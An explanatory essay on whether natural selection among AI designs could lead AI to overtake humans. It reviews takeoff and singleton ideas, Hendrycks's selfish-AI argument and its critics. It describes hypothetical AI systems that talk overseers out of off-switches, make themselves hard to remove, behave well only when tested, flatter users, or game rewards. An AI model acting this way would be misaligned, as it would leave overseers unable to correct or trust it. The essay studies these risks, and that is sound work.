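# Would AI overtake humans? Natural selection among AI designs and the argument over takeoff and dominance

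## What would it mean for AI to overtake humans?

The idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could displace humans as the dominant force on Earth is nearly as old as Darwin's *Origin of Species*. In its most familiar form, one very capable system escapes its makers' control and takes over. In the evolutionary form, no system has to escape. Instead, companies, armies and ordinary users keep the AI systems that serve them best and drop the others. Systems that tend to be kept and copied become common, and after enough rounds of selection, AI that nobody in particular chose could be running most of the world. Whether this would happen, how fast, and whether it would be bad are separate questions.

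### Dominance

Dominance means having the deciding say over resources and what happens next. It differs from both intelligence and numbers. AI systems beat the best humans at Go and predict the structures of proteins, but neither ability gives them a say in anything, and chickens outnumber people several times over without dominating them. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes an essay on AI as "normal technology" that divides the ambiguous term "intelligence" into capability and power. The essay forecasts that control will stay mainly with people and organizations even when AI is advanced.

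Still, ability and numbers can turn into power. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes three ways AI could gain it. A system might be so good at useful things, such as making money, designing weapons or spreading misinformation, that it gets its way, which the survey calls supercapability. Because software is easy to copy, there might also be an enormous number of merely competent systems that cooperate, which it calls supernumerosity. Or people might hand power to an AI that doesn't seek it, as when an army gives one control of its drones.

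In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales names several kinds of loss that humans could suffer. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer get food and shelter, form friendships or build decent lives. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. AI dominance, as used here, means that AI systems hold the influence humanity has lost through disenfranchisement. People could still live well without a say, as a well-kept dog does. But they would have lost a safeguard against extinction, because many decisions now lie with people who care whether humanity continues.

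AI can gain power without humans losing any. If an AI system found a much cheaper way to generate energy, both it and the people around it might be able to do more than before. Bales thinks writers on takeover have neglected the step from AI gaining power to humans losing it. He concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting that much is speculative.

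### Takeoff, singletons and multipolar scenarios

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. The usual explanation for a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. In a singularity scenario, this happens so quickly that humans can no longer follow or steer events. Bales also describes a money loop, in which profitable AI attracts research funding, which produces better and more profitable AI. Diminishing returns could slow either loop, so acceleration isn't inevitable.

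How many powers remain after a takeoff is a separate question from how long the takeoff took. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), uses "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom also counts a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, if it coordinates the whole world tightly enough. A singleton may contain plenty of variety, as a liberal state does.

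In a multipolar scenario, by contrast, many AIs, firms or states keep competing and none controls the rest. A fast takeoff makes a singleton easier to imagine, because whoever takes off first could stop the others from catching up. But a slow takeoff could also end in a singleton, through treaty, conquest or gradual agreement. The important difference for evolutionary arguments is that a singleton could deliberately change which traits succeed, and so stop a competition that was heading toward a terrible outcome, whereas nobody in a multipolar world could do that alone.

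### Natural selection without biology

The biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for natural selection without mentioning animals, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies them to AI. Individuals must differ (variation), later versions must resemble the earlier ones they came from (heredity, which Hendrycks calls "retention"), and how much individuals reproduce must depend on how they differ. Natural selection occurs wherever all three conditions hold, whatever the individuals are made of.

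Suppose a company uses an AI model to answer customer complaints. An engineer copies the model, trains the copy further on last year's complaints, and rewrites its instructions to make it more apologetic. Both versions answer customers for a month. The apologetic one closes more complaints, so the company drops the original and makes all its next copies from the apologetic one. This is selection because the versions differed, new copies inherit their parent's traits, and the difference between the versions determined which one the company copied. If the manager had chosen by coin toss, one version would still have spread, but by luck rather than selection. Nobody at the company set out to run an evolutionary process, and nobody checked whether the apologetic version solves problems or just gets customers to give up.

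An agent's design is its heritable part: its weights (the numbers it learned in training), code, instructions and goals. A design's fitness is the rate at which it produces copies or descendants in a given environment. A lineage is a design and all its descendants.

Over many rounds of copying, a small difference in fitness can be enough for one design to displace another. Suppose a new design starts out as 1% of the copies in use, and in every round each of its copies produces 1.2 times as many new copies as each of its rival's. It passes half of the total after 26 rounds and reaches about 99% after 50. Fifty rounds take more than a thousand years if each is a human generation, but about four years if each is a monthly software update.

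Hendrycks uses web browsers as an everyday example of natural selection among designs. Microsoft favored Internet Explorer and at one point kept users from removing it, but it became slow and insecure, people left, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so the winning design spread even into a competing product. Imitation is enough for this kind of selection, without exact copying, as long as each new version resembles the last.

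Natural selection among AI designs differs from the training of a single model. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system attempts a task, receives a reward signal that reflects how well it did, and changes slightly to do better next time. This is more like an animal learning than a species evolving, because no rival copies leave more or fewer descendants. Selection begins once several models exist and something determines which ones people keep using, copying and building on. In practice the two processes overlap somewhat, since developers often train several candidates and keep the best.

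The distinction matters because either training or competition can go wrong on its own. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was supposed to win a boat-racing video game. Its makers rewarded it for points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. That was a failure of training and didn't involve competition between developers. Even if every developer trained exactly the model it wanted, the models of the least scrupulous developers might still crowd out everyone else's.

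### Two claims about goals

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's case for it, as Bales and colleagues present it, rests on a narrow idea of intelligence as skill in finding means to ends. A machine could have a great deal of that skill and use it all to count blades of grass. The philosophers Müller and Cannon accept this but object that only a richer intelligence, able to reflect on its own goals, would threaten humanity, and that such a mind would look for ethical coherence and might not keep its original goal. Bales and colleagues answer that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. A different worry, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is harder to dismiss. Human intentions,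 training material and technical limits all constrain the goals of real systems, so those goals won't be chosen at random. Orthogonality means that high intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, but we can't use it to estimate which goals a machine is likely to have.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would want the same means, such as survival and resources. Many add goal stability, the preservation of the goals themselves. An AI that wanted only to prove theorems could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs. An AI that wanted to do nothing would have no use for money, so the claim covers a wide variety of goals but not all of them. Gallow examined several of the proposed means and found some plausible and others not. Salib doubts that self-improvement is one of these means, because an AI might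 be unable to control the goals of its improved successor and so would have reason to hold back. The claim also presupposes that AI systems will have goals, and Drexler argues that people can, and should, build advanced AI that has none in the relevant sense.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, an AI system would have reasons to seek power, by gathering resources and avoiding being switched off, even if it were never copied and had no rivals. Natural selection among AI designs could produce similar behaviour whatever the systems' reasons. Hendrycks argues that competition would favour selfish AI designs, and by "selfish" he means their behaviour, not their intent. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke doesn't plan this. The behaviour spread because flukes that did it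 left more offspring.

The two routes are open to different objections, so rebutting one argument doesn't rebut the other. If Drexler is right, instrumental convergence hardly applies, but a goalless system that people like to copy will still spread. Selection between rivals stops if a single careful developer controls all the AI in the world, but that developer's one system might still have reason to seek power. The arguments aren't fully independent, though, because both assume that humans won't or can't correct what they see happening.

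### From Butler to Moravec

In June 1863, Samuel Butler made the evolutionary argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* in Christchurch, New Zealand, signed "Cellarius". He wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that usefulness to man shaped them as natural selection shaped living things. Small watches, he thought, might one day drive big clocks to extinction. He asked what creature would succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth" and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". But he recognised that machines would depend on humans until they could reproduce without them. He reused the material in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and Darwin took offence, according to John Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man*.

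A century later, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) reached a similar conclusion without relying on selection in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This is the original form of the idea of recursive self-improvement. Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention man need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The longer version of the passage on Bookmate includes this condition, but organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations leaves it out.

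*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes a timeline of early ideas that quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that the major nations would have to choose between surrendering control to "mechanical ministers" and being dominated by nations that already had. Cade expected this multipolar race to end in a singleton, with one supreme authority over the whole Earth.

The roboticist Hans Moravec combined the Darwinian and self-improving strands in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that culture has been evolving alongside genes, and much faster, but still needs human bodies to carry it. In passages quoted on organism.earth, the takeover is complete once machines can handle their own maintenance, reproduction and self-improvement, and human DNA has then "lost the evolutionary race". Butler's machines lacked the ability to reproduce. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book,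 Preface*, recalled that the earlier book had predicted humanlike performance on a $10,000 personal computer in forty years, or about 2028.

### Three claims that often run together

People who write about AI overtaking humans tend to make three claims together: that AI could surpass humans, that competition would make it do so, and that the result would be bad. Each needs its own evidence, because the first is a technical claim about what machines can do, the second is a social claim about how firms and states behave under pressure, and the third depends on what one values.

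Early writers who expected machines to surpass humans differed on whether competition would play a part and whether the outcome would be bad. Good's machine surpasses human intelligence by designing its successors, and competition plays no part. Moravec believed that machines would surpass people and that competition favoured them. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* he wrote that robots could displace us from existence "rather quickly", and that this alarmed him less than it did many others because he considered them our progeny. Butler promised that the machines would treat humans kindly as domestic animals, then a page later called for war to the death against them. Good, in a 1970 piece that Muehlhauser quotes, imagined machines continuing after human extinction with none of them conscious. He valued such a world at zero, which he thought better than the many human societies in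 which most people had lived in misery. Bales leaves open whether being overtaken would be bad, noting only that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it.

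## Why might natural selection favour AIs over humans?

Butler and Moravec asserted that competition would lead machines to surpass us. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety tried to derive that conclusion from general facts about evolution. Hendrycks argues that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. If both premises hold, the most influential AI agents will tend to be selfish, and humans will lose control to them. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) repeats the argument and adds that natural selection will inevitably produce some misalignment, meaning a gap between what AI systems do and what people want from them.

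### What "selfish" means here

Hendrycks uses "selfish" roughly as biologists do, for behaviour that helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. Altruistic behaviour helps someone else's information to spread. Male lions that kill a rival's cubs leave more offspring, because a lioness who loses her cubs is ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made males kind to all cubs would therefore soon die out. Hendrycks cites an estimate that killings by rival males account for a quarter of cub deaths.

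By this definition, an AI that automates a task and leaves a worker jobless behaves selfishly, even if it has no concept of a human. A chatbot that begs people not to turn it off also behaves selfishly if the begging makes them keep it running.

Behaviour counts as selfish here if it helps the information an individual carries survive, even if the individual does not. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic if we look only at the bee, but the sting is selfish in this sense because she shares much of her genetic information with the queen and her siblings, and the sting helps that information survive. Hendrycks likewise calls an AI selfish if it is generous to other AIs and indifferent to people.

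An AI can be selfish in this sense without seeking power. In his appendix, Hendrycks notes that an agent might spread better by giving resources to its offspring, or even by sacrificing itself for close relatives. This is in slight tension with the rest of the paper, which expects successful AIs to preserve themselves and seek power. The two claims are consistent only if self-preservation and power-seeking usually help a design to spread, and that needs an argument for each environment.

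This definition is so broad that it risks making the premise about selfishness true by definition. Selection favours whatever spreads, and any spreading that harms somebody will count as selfish. The premise could still be wrong about how much humans would be harmed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives more specific conditions under which selection might favour traits such as aggression, deception and spite. This could happen if developers select systems on their performance relative to other agents, so that one agent's loss is another's gain, or if the agents' objectives directly conflict, as when several of them try to control a limited resource. These conditions fit two trading agents in the same market well, but mostly don't fit two translation programs, because neither translates any better by sabotaging the other. So the premise is much more plausible for AI in finance,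 war and politics than for AI in general.

### Do Lewontin's conditions hold for AI?

Hendrycks argues convincingly that AI meets each of Lewontin's conditions. He expects variation because people want different things from AI. An army wants defence, a company wants profit, and a private user wants an assistant that knows her habits. He also thinks that groups of varied agents make better decisions than any one agent. He argues that this wouldn't give AIs a reason to keep humans around, because a jury may be wiser than a single expert, but not if it includes toddlers.

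AIs would vary less if one developer supplied everybody. Hendrycks imagines a lab called OpenMind that finds a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence and sells it so cheaply that few others bother to build their own. Its trustworthy researchers then shape nearly all the AI in the world. He thinks this is highly unlikely. Even in a milder case, where thousands of products use a handful of models, there would be less variation in weights, though customers could still vary the instructions and further training.

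The heredity condition is even easier to meet, because developers can copy a model exactly, adjust an old one, or train a new one to imitate it. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked last time.

Some AI systems reproduce more than others because people adopt them more. Being useful helps a system spread, but Hendrycks thinks that merely seeming useful or being hard to remove could also work. If a company has one AI system that it could switch off this afternoon and another that its payroll, scheduling and customer records depend on, it will switch off the first when money gets tight, even if the first does better work.

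Hendrycks backs the three conditions with the Price equation, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. It is usually written:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of offspring or copies it leaves, Δz is the difference in trait value between its copies and itself, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term measures how much the trait changes in transmission, and neither term refers to genes.

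An example with invented numbers shows what each term does. Suppose that half of a hundred agents never break a rule, and the other half break one whenever nobody would notice. Each rule-keeper leaves one copy, and each rule-breaker leaves 1.1 on average. The selection term is about 2.4 percentage points, so the rule-breakers' share rises from 50% to 52.4% in a single round. Now suppose that inspectors catch and correct one in ten of the new rule-breaking copies. The transmission term is then about minus 5.2 points, so the rule-breakers' share falls from 50% to 47.1%, even though selection favours rule-breaking as strongly as before.

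Hendrycks concludes that natural selection is assured once the basic conditions hold, and that only its intensity remains in question. He expects it to be intense if AIs adapt quickly, there are many varieties of them, and economic or international competition is fierce. But strong enough correction can overcome even intense selection, so the basic conditions do not determine the outcome.

Hendrycks replies that inspectors can correct only what they find. Human societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without getting rid of either, because many people behave well only when they might get caught. Volkswagen installed software that made its cars run cleanly during emissions tests and pollute more on the road. An AI able to recognise a test could do something similar. If the inspectors in the example caught only one rule-breaker in fifty, the rule-breakers'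 share would start rising again.

### How delegation turns into loss of control

The claim that selection may come to dominate AI development depends on what firms and armies do under pressure. Hendrycks illustrates how this could happen with a fictional story, part of which is about a company that uses AI for advertising.

At first, employees describe each ad in detail and check what the AI produces. After a year without serious mistakes, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them. Instead of describing each ad, it tells the AI to come up with a new campaign based on what worked before. To carry out its plans, the AI needs a bank account, then control over other AIs, and then the power to hire and fire. Each step saves time. A rival that insists on human approval for everything is slower and more expensive, so it loses business.

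Meanwhile, companies have been giving their agents different rules. One company orders its agent never to break the law, while another orders its agent only to avoid getting caught. The two agents behave identically most of the time, but occasionally an illegal move would be profitable and hard to detect, and only the second agent can make it. Over time, that agent's owner earns more and expands, and competitors copy what seems to be working.

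In the last part of the story, the agents affect their own survival, though nobody ever stages a coup. Some persuade their overseers that an easily accessible off-switch makes a system less reliable. Others become part of power grids or financial systems that nobody dares to interrupt. Eventually AIs develop the next AIs, perhaps with hundreds or thousands of modifications an hour, and the original designers' intentions no longer matter much.

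The argument's weakest claim is that an agent with looser rules will generally do better. Such an agent has more options, but they can hurt it if other people know it has them. Customers may not want to hand their accounts to an agent with a reputation for cheating, and an insurer may refuse to cover it. If regulators could verify that an agent never breaks the law, its strictness might even attract customers. Which agent does better depends on how often cheats get caught and how much they lose when they do.

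Hendrycks accepts that developers have commercial reasons to make AI safe, but he thinks the desire for performance has outweighed them so far. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models picked up abilities that their makers neither planned nor predicted. At each stage developers accepted less understanding in return for more performance. This is good evidence that they will give up understanding, but weaker evidence that they will accept danger, since Deep Blue was safe mostly because it could only play chess.

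The pressure to delegate is starkest in war. Hendrycks imagines commanders who believe that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that they will certainly be defeated if the enemy does this and they don't. If they think defeat would be about as bad as losing control, they will delegate, and so will the enemy. Neither side then has an advantage over the other, and if the two risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one side loses control of its weapons.

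The war example doesn't involve evolution. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist even where nothing can adapt. The two armies would have the same reason to delegate even if their AI systems never changed. Hendrycks tends to treat the two pressures as one. He also gives little weight to the distinction between natural and artificial selection, which gives him a quick reply to Boudry and Friederich's objection, in *The Selfish Machine*, that humans do the selecting. In his view, a person who picks the most competitive system is part of the process of natural selection.

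### Why animal cooperation might not extend to us

Evolution also produces a great deal of kindness. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night and might otherwise starve. Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms biologists use to explain such behaviour could also make AI good to people, and argues that most of them would leave humans out.

**Kin selection** favours helping relatives, because they are likely to carry the same genes. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when rb > c, where r is how closely the helper and recipient are related, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Relatedness must therefore exceed the ratio of cost to benefit. Hendrycks states this condition backwards, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion. Relatedness between humans and AIs is about zero, so no benefit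 to us, however large, would make up for any cost to them.

His comparison with cows is less useful. He says that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't like AIs to treat us the way we treat cows. But r measures how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the same gene for helping, not overall similarity, and by that measure we are no more closely related to cows than to AIs.

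One implication of Hamilton's rule supports Hendrycks. Relatedness (r) between full siblings is one half, so selection favours helping a sibling only if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. For exact copies of one AI design, surrounded by different designs, r is close to 1. Selection would then favour almost any sacrifice in which a fellow copy gains more than the helper loses. Such copies could be far more loyal to each other than human siblings are, with no corresponding reason to be loyal to us.

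**Reciprocity**, which doesn't require kinship, means that one agent helps another in expectation of a return favour or to earn a good reputation. In the standard model of direct reciprocity, helping is worthwhile if the chance of meeting again exceeds the ratio of what the helper loses to what the recipient gains. Hendrycks thinks reciprocity could work between humans and AIs of roughly equal ability, but not once AIs are far more capable, because we would have so little to offer them, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same comparison with gorillas and adds that involving humans in decisions would slow AIs down.

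Trade can benefit both parties even when one is better at everything, because the stronger party's time is limited. But the weaker party may not earn enough to live on, and software that can copy itself is short of time only while it is short of computers. A better objection to the idea that AIs would outcompete humans is that humans own the computers and power stations and have the legal right to switch things off, which gives them a lot to offer for as long as that remains true.

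*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines when alignment is advantageous for AI, and finds that selection can undermine the dependence on humans that made it so. Humans also have to target their support at the AI that benefits them, which takes effort or money. If everyone shares the benefits equally, people do better by leaving this to others, so selection works against the human behaviour that keeps AI aligned. For example, when someone pays extra for a scrupulous AI system, most of the benefit goes to other people. Hendrycks expected reciprocity to fail when AIs no longer needed us, but on this account it could fail earlier, because too few people make the effort to support aligned AI.

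Concern for reputation might give AIs a reason to treat humans well even after direct exchange ends. People who are cruel to dogs lose the trust of other people, even though dogs can't repay anyone. If AIs judged one another partly by how they treated humans, an AI that betrayed us could lose the trust of other AIs even after we had become useless. Hendrycks doesn't rule this out, but nothing in evolutionary theory implies that AIs would judge one another this way.

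**Group selection** is the idea that groups of cooperators can outcompete groups of egoists, even if egoists do well within any one group. Hendrycks replies that a mixed group of humans and AIs would have to outcompete an all-AI group, which it would do only if the humans added something. He also warns that group selection can worsen relations between groups. Chimpanzees cooperate within their own troop but attack other troops mercilessly.

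Group selection could be stronger among AIs than among animals. Cooperative groups usually break down because an egoist gets in and exploits the rest, but AIs that could read each other's code might spot egoists and keep them out. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues more generally that evolving AIs would be under the same pressure to cooperate as living things. He also suggests that extra resources bring diminishing benefits, so advanced AIs may have no incentive to keep expanding. If so, they would have less reason to take what we need. But pressure to cooperate with one another wouldn't necessarily lead AIs to cooperate with us. And if even a few lineages kept expanding, they would eventually outnumber those that had stopped.

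Some people rely on **morality** instead, expecting a sufficiently intelligent AI to realise that harming humans is wrong. Hendrycks answers that this would work only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for humans, and AIs acted on them. A powerful AI that believed in maximizing total pleasure might decide that humans use too much space and energy, and replace us with happier digital minds. Natural selection is also a problem, because if an AI's scruples drive customers away, designs with scruples become rare, however sound their ethics.

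So Hendrycks is right that none of these mechanisms protects humans automatically. Only reciprocity could protect us for some time, and it depends on conditions of ownership and control that could last for decades or disappear quickly.

### Is selfishness the reason for concern?

Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao challenge this line of argument in a 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous". The title presupposes the danger but rejects selfishness as the explanation. Hendrycks's own examples give good reason to separate the danger from selfishness.

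One problem is that his argument uses "selfish" in two senses. He defines selfishness by its effects, and by that definition a program that puts a typist out of work is selfish. But he concludes that selfish AIs will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". That is a claim about motives, and it doesn't follow from the definition, because the program that replaced the typist may do whatever people ask of it.

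*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the selection pressures on AI do not produce selfishness at all. Organisms typically desire domination because they evolved to look after themselves and their offspring. People select AI for being useful, which makes it submissive or sycophantic instead. The paper argues that the main danger of such systems is that they confirm whatever their users already believe, and it cites cases in which chatbots encouraged people into psychosis or suicide.

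Hendrycks also predicts sycophancy, for much the same reason. If people reward an AI for answers they think are true, it can learn to tell them what they expect to hear. The disagreement is partly about words, because a flattering chatbot acts submissive but is selfish by Hendrycks's definition if the flattery keeps it in use at the user's expense. The two papers disagree more substantively about whether such systems would ever try to take control, and the flattery doesn't settle that.

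Something can be selfish in the evolutionary sense without being dangerous. Wheat has spread its genes over much of the world's farmland, and we are mostly glad of it because wheat spreads by feeding us. AIs could also be dangerous without being selfish. Even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted and had no tendency to promote itself, companies would still replace employees with cheaper systems, and armies would still hand over decisions that people make too slowly. Humans as a whole could end up with very little say.

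The effect on humans depends less on whether an AI design is selfish than on whether it needs humans to do well in order to spread. Even a thoroughly selfish design has to serve us while it has that need, but without it, a design that means us no harm could still crowd us out. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* describes a version of this result in which selection may favour an AI population that still does some things that benefit humans, but not enough to prevent human decline as AI becomes more abundant.

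The premise about selfishness could therefore be replaced with a weaker one, that the traits which help AI to spread will gradually stop depending on human welfare. Lewontin's conditions should stay, but they support the argument less than Hendrycks suggests. He also applies them to car designs and political parties, and explains that these pose no comparable threat because cars aren't agents and parties can't exist without people. That explanation relies on independence from humans rather than selfishness.

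The argument depends most on the premise that competition will force people to hand decisions to AI and relax their checks on it. If that happens, humans could lose control even to AI that isn't meaningfully selfish. Otherwise, selfish designs will have few opportunities, and humans can correct the ones that appear.

Without selfishness, or something close to it, Hendrycks can't show that the loss of control would be hard to reverse. People who had merely delegated too much could notice the mistake and take their decisions back, at least while they still knew how to make them. That would be much harder if selection had made the systems good at hiding their faults and difficult to remove.

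## Is AI development more like natural selection or like breeding?

Hendrycks counts a person who picks the most competitive AI as part of natural selection. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think this is a mistake. In *The Selfish Machine*, they agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and it has produced docile animals such as cocker spaniels. They argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection broad enough to cover breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only when there is no breeder.

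### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich take their framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in a 2009 book that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Lewontin's conditions are only the minimum. Most computer viruses, for example, are marginal cases because they copy themselves but never mutate. An empire is also a marginal case because it can outgrow its rivals without having offspring.

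One point of comparison is how accurately copies are made. For selection to work, offspring must closely resemble their parents but still differ from one another. The cells of animals and plants generally make no more than one error for every ten billion letters of DNA they copy. Computers can copy a model without any errors, so variation in AI has to come from other sources, mostly developers who retrain or redesign models. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never settles whether these changes would be small accidents or large, deliberate leaps.

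Darwinian evolution also works best where a small change in design makes a small difference to success. Biologists call this a smooth fitness landscape, and it lets a lineage improve step by step. AI is mixed, since slight changes to a model's weights usually change its behaviour slightly, but one wrong character can stop a program from running. AI looks more Darwinian on reproductive specialization. In animals, egg and sperm cells pass on genes, while other cells, such as liver cells, don't. Similarly, a company may run thousands of copies of a model for its customers, but the next model descends from the files its developers keep.

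Success should also depend on an individual's own features rather than its circumstances. AI doesn't fully meet this condition, because a model that comes preinstalled on a popular phone can spread without being better than its rivals.

AI also differs from the standard case in how traits spread. Animals inherit genes from their parents, but AI developers borrow freely from competitors, so one system can combine traits from many lineages. Boudry and Friederich think this mixing weakens natural selection. But they acknowledge that bacteria often swap genes between lineages, and bacteria still evolve resistance to antibiotics. Mixed ancestry is therefore a weak reason to think that AI won't evolve in a dangerous way.

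Boudry and Friederich base their case mainly on directedness, meaning how far intelligent agents guide the process. Engineers can guide variation because they have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. They can also guide selection by deciding which variants to keep, which Boudry and Friederich think matters more. Even if every change to an AI system were random, people who consistently kept the docile versions would end up with docile AI.

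Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had earlier raised a different doubt about evolution outside biology. His post *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) responds to Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to "trying to get rid of gravitation". Metzger thought selection pressure was unavoidable wherever competitors for limited resources could pass on their characteristics. According to *[SEQ RERUN] No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky uses the Price equation to show that selection achieves a lot only under much stricter conditions. Traits and fitness must vary substantially and be strongly correlated. The correlation must persist over many generations, with faithful inheritance, fresh variation and frequent births.

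Selection spreads a useful trait only if new copies inherit it reliably enough. Suppose a rare design has a trait that lets each copy make 1.2 times as many new copies as a rival's. If one new copy in a hundred loses the trait, the effective advantage falls only to 1.188, and the design still takes over. If one in five loses it, the advantage falls to 0.96 and the trait dwindles, even though each copy that has it makes more new copies than a rival does.

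This is a serious problem for the idea that companies evolve, because a new company can't copy an old one's culture reliably. It is less serious for AI, since software copies perfectly. But perfect copies provide no new variation, and developers change a great deal at once when they build a new flagship model. There have also been few generations of such models. Fine-tuned models (existing models trained a little further) and rewritten prompts fit Yudkowsky's conditions better, because anyone can take one, alter it slightly and pass it on within hours. If AI starts to evolve in a Darwinian way, it will probably start with these fine-tuned models and prompts.

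### Why breeding makes animals docile

In nearly any wild environment, animals that protect themselves and secure food leave more offspring than those that don't, so evolution has repeatedly produced self-preservation. With dogs, however, people often kill those that attack humans, or at least don't let them breed, so dogs that are aggressive toward humans leave fewer descendants. Both cases meet Lewontin's conditions, but they lead to opposite temperaments.

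Natural selection and breeding differ in who controls reproduction, which is also the most common test of whether an animal is domesticated. House cats only partly pass this test because most choose their own mates. An animal population goes feral when it escapes human control and starts breeding on its own again.

By this test, AI is thoroughly domesticated. Boudry and Friederich point out that people decided to build GPT-5. GPT-4 didn't produce it by competing with other language models in the wild and making altered copies of itself. Some developers use genetic algorithms, which generate many variants of a program, keep the best and repeat, but people decide when to start and stop them.

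Boudry and Friederich admit that domesticated doesn't mean safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could fully control the reproduction of AI that it had bred to kill. Breeders also get traits they didn't want. People improved crops for thousands of years without understanding genetics, and potatoes often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

Darwin described unconscious selection as falling between deliberate breeding and natural selection. People favour certain animals without planning to change the breed, but the breed changes anyway. Much of the market for AI seems to work like this. Someone who keeps using the friendliest assistant isn't trying to shape later assistants, but developers notice what people keep using. Boudry and Friederich mention unconscious selection but mostly contrast foresighted selection with blind selection, so they give too little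 attention to AI traits that spread through human choices without anyone intending it.

They consider whether market competition might produce selfish AI that nobody wants, and reply that competition has often made dangerous technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who want to fly safely, and regulators and courts punish lapses. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

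These examples show that competition needn't reward recklessness, but they depend on people noticing the danger. A plane crash is public, and everyone knows which airline was involved. If an AI system slowly makes its users more dependent on it, they may never notice, and some will recommend it to friends. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aviation because it has many uses and its inner workings are obscure, but they deny that either difference would favour selfishness. Their denial is plausible for systems whose faults show up in testing or use, but not for systems that benefit from hiding their faults.

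### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on what they call evolvable AI. Its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, defines this as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. In an ecosystem scenario, a trait can spread just because it gets a system copied more often, even if nobody likes it.

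Their best evidence about ecosystems comes from programs much simpler than modern AI. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray wrote more than thirty years ago, small self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time inside a computer. Copying errors acted as mutations, and Ray set the programs no goal. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, shorter and faster programs spread first. Then parasites appeared, which could reproduce only by using other programs, followed by programs with immunity and hyper-parasites that exploited the parasites. Tierra is good evidence that cheating will emerge among programs that copy themselves freely, but Ray's programs could do so from the start, so it is not evidence that AI is about to gain that ability.

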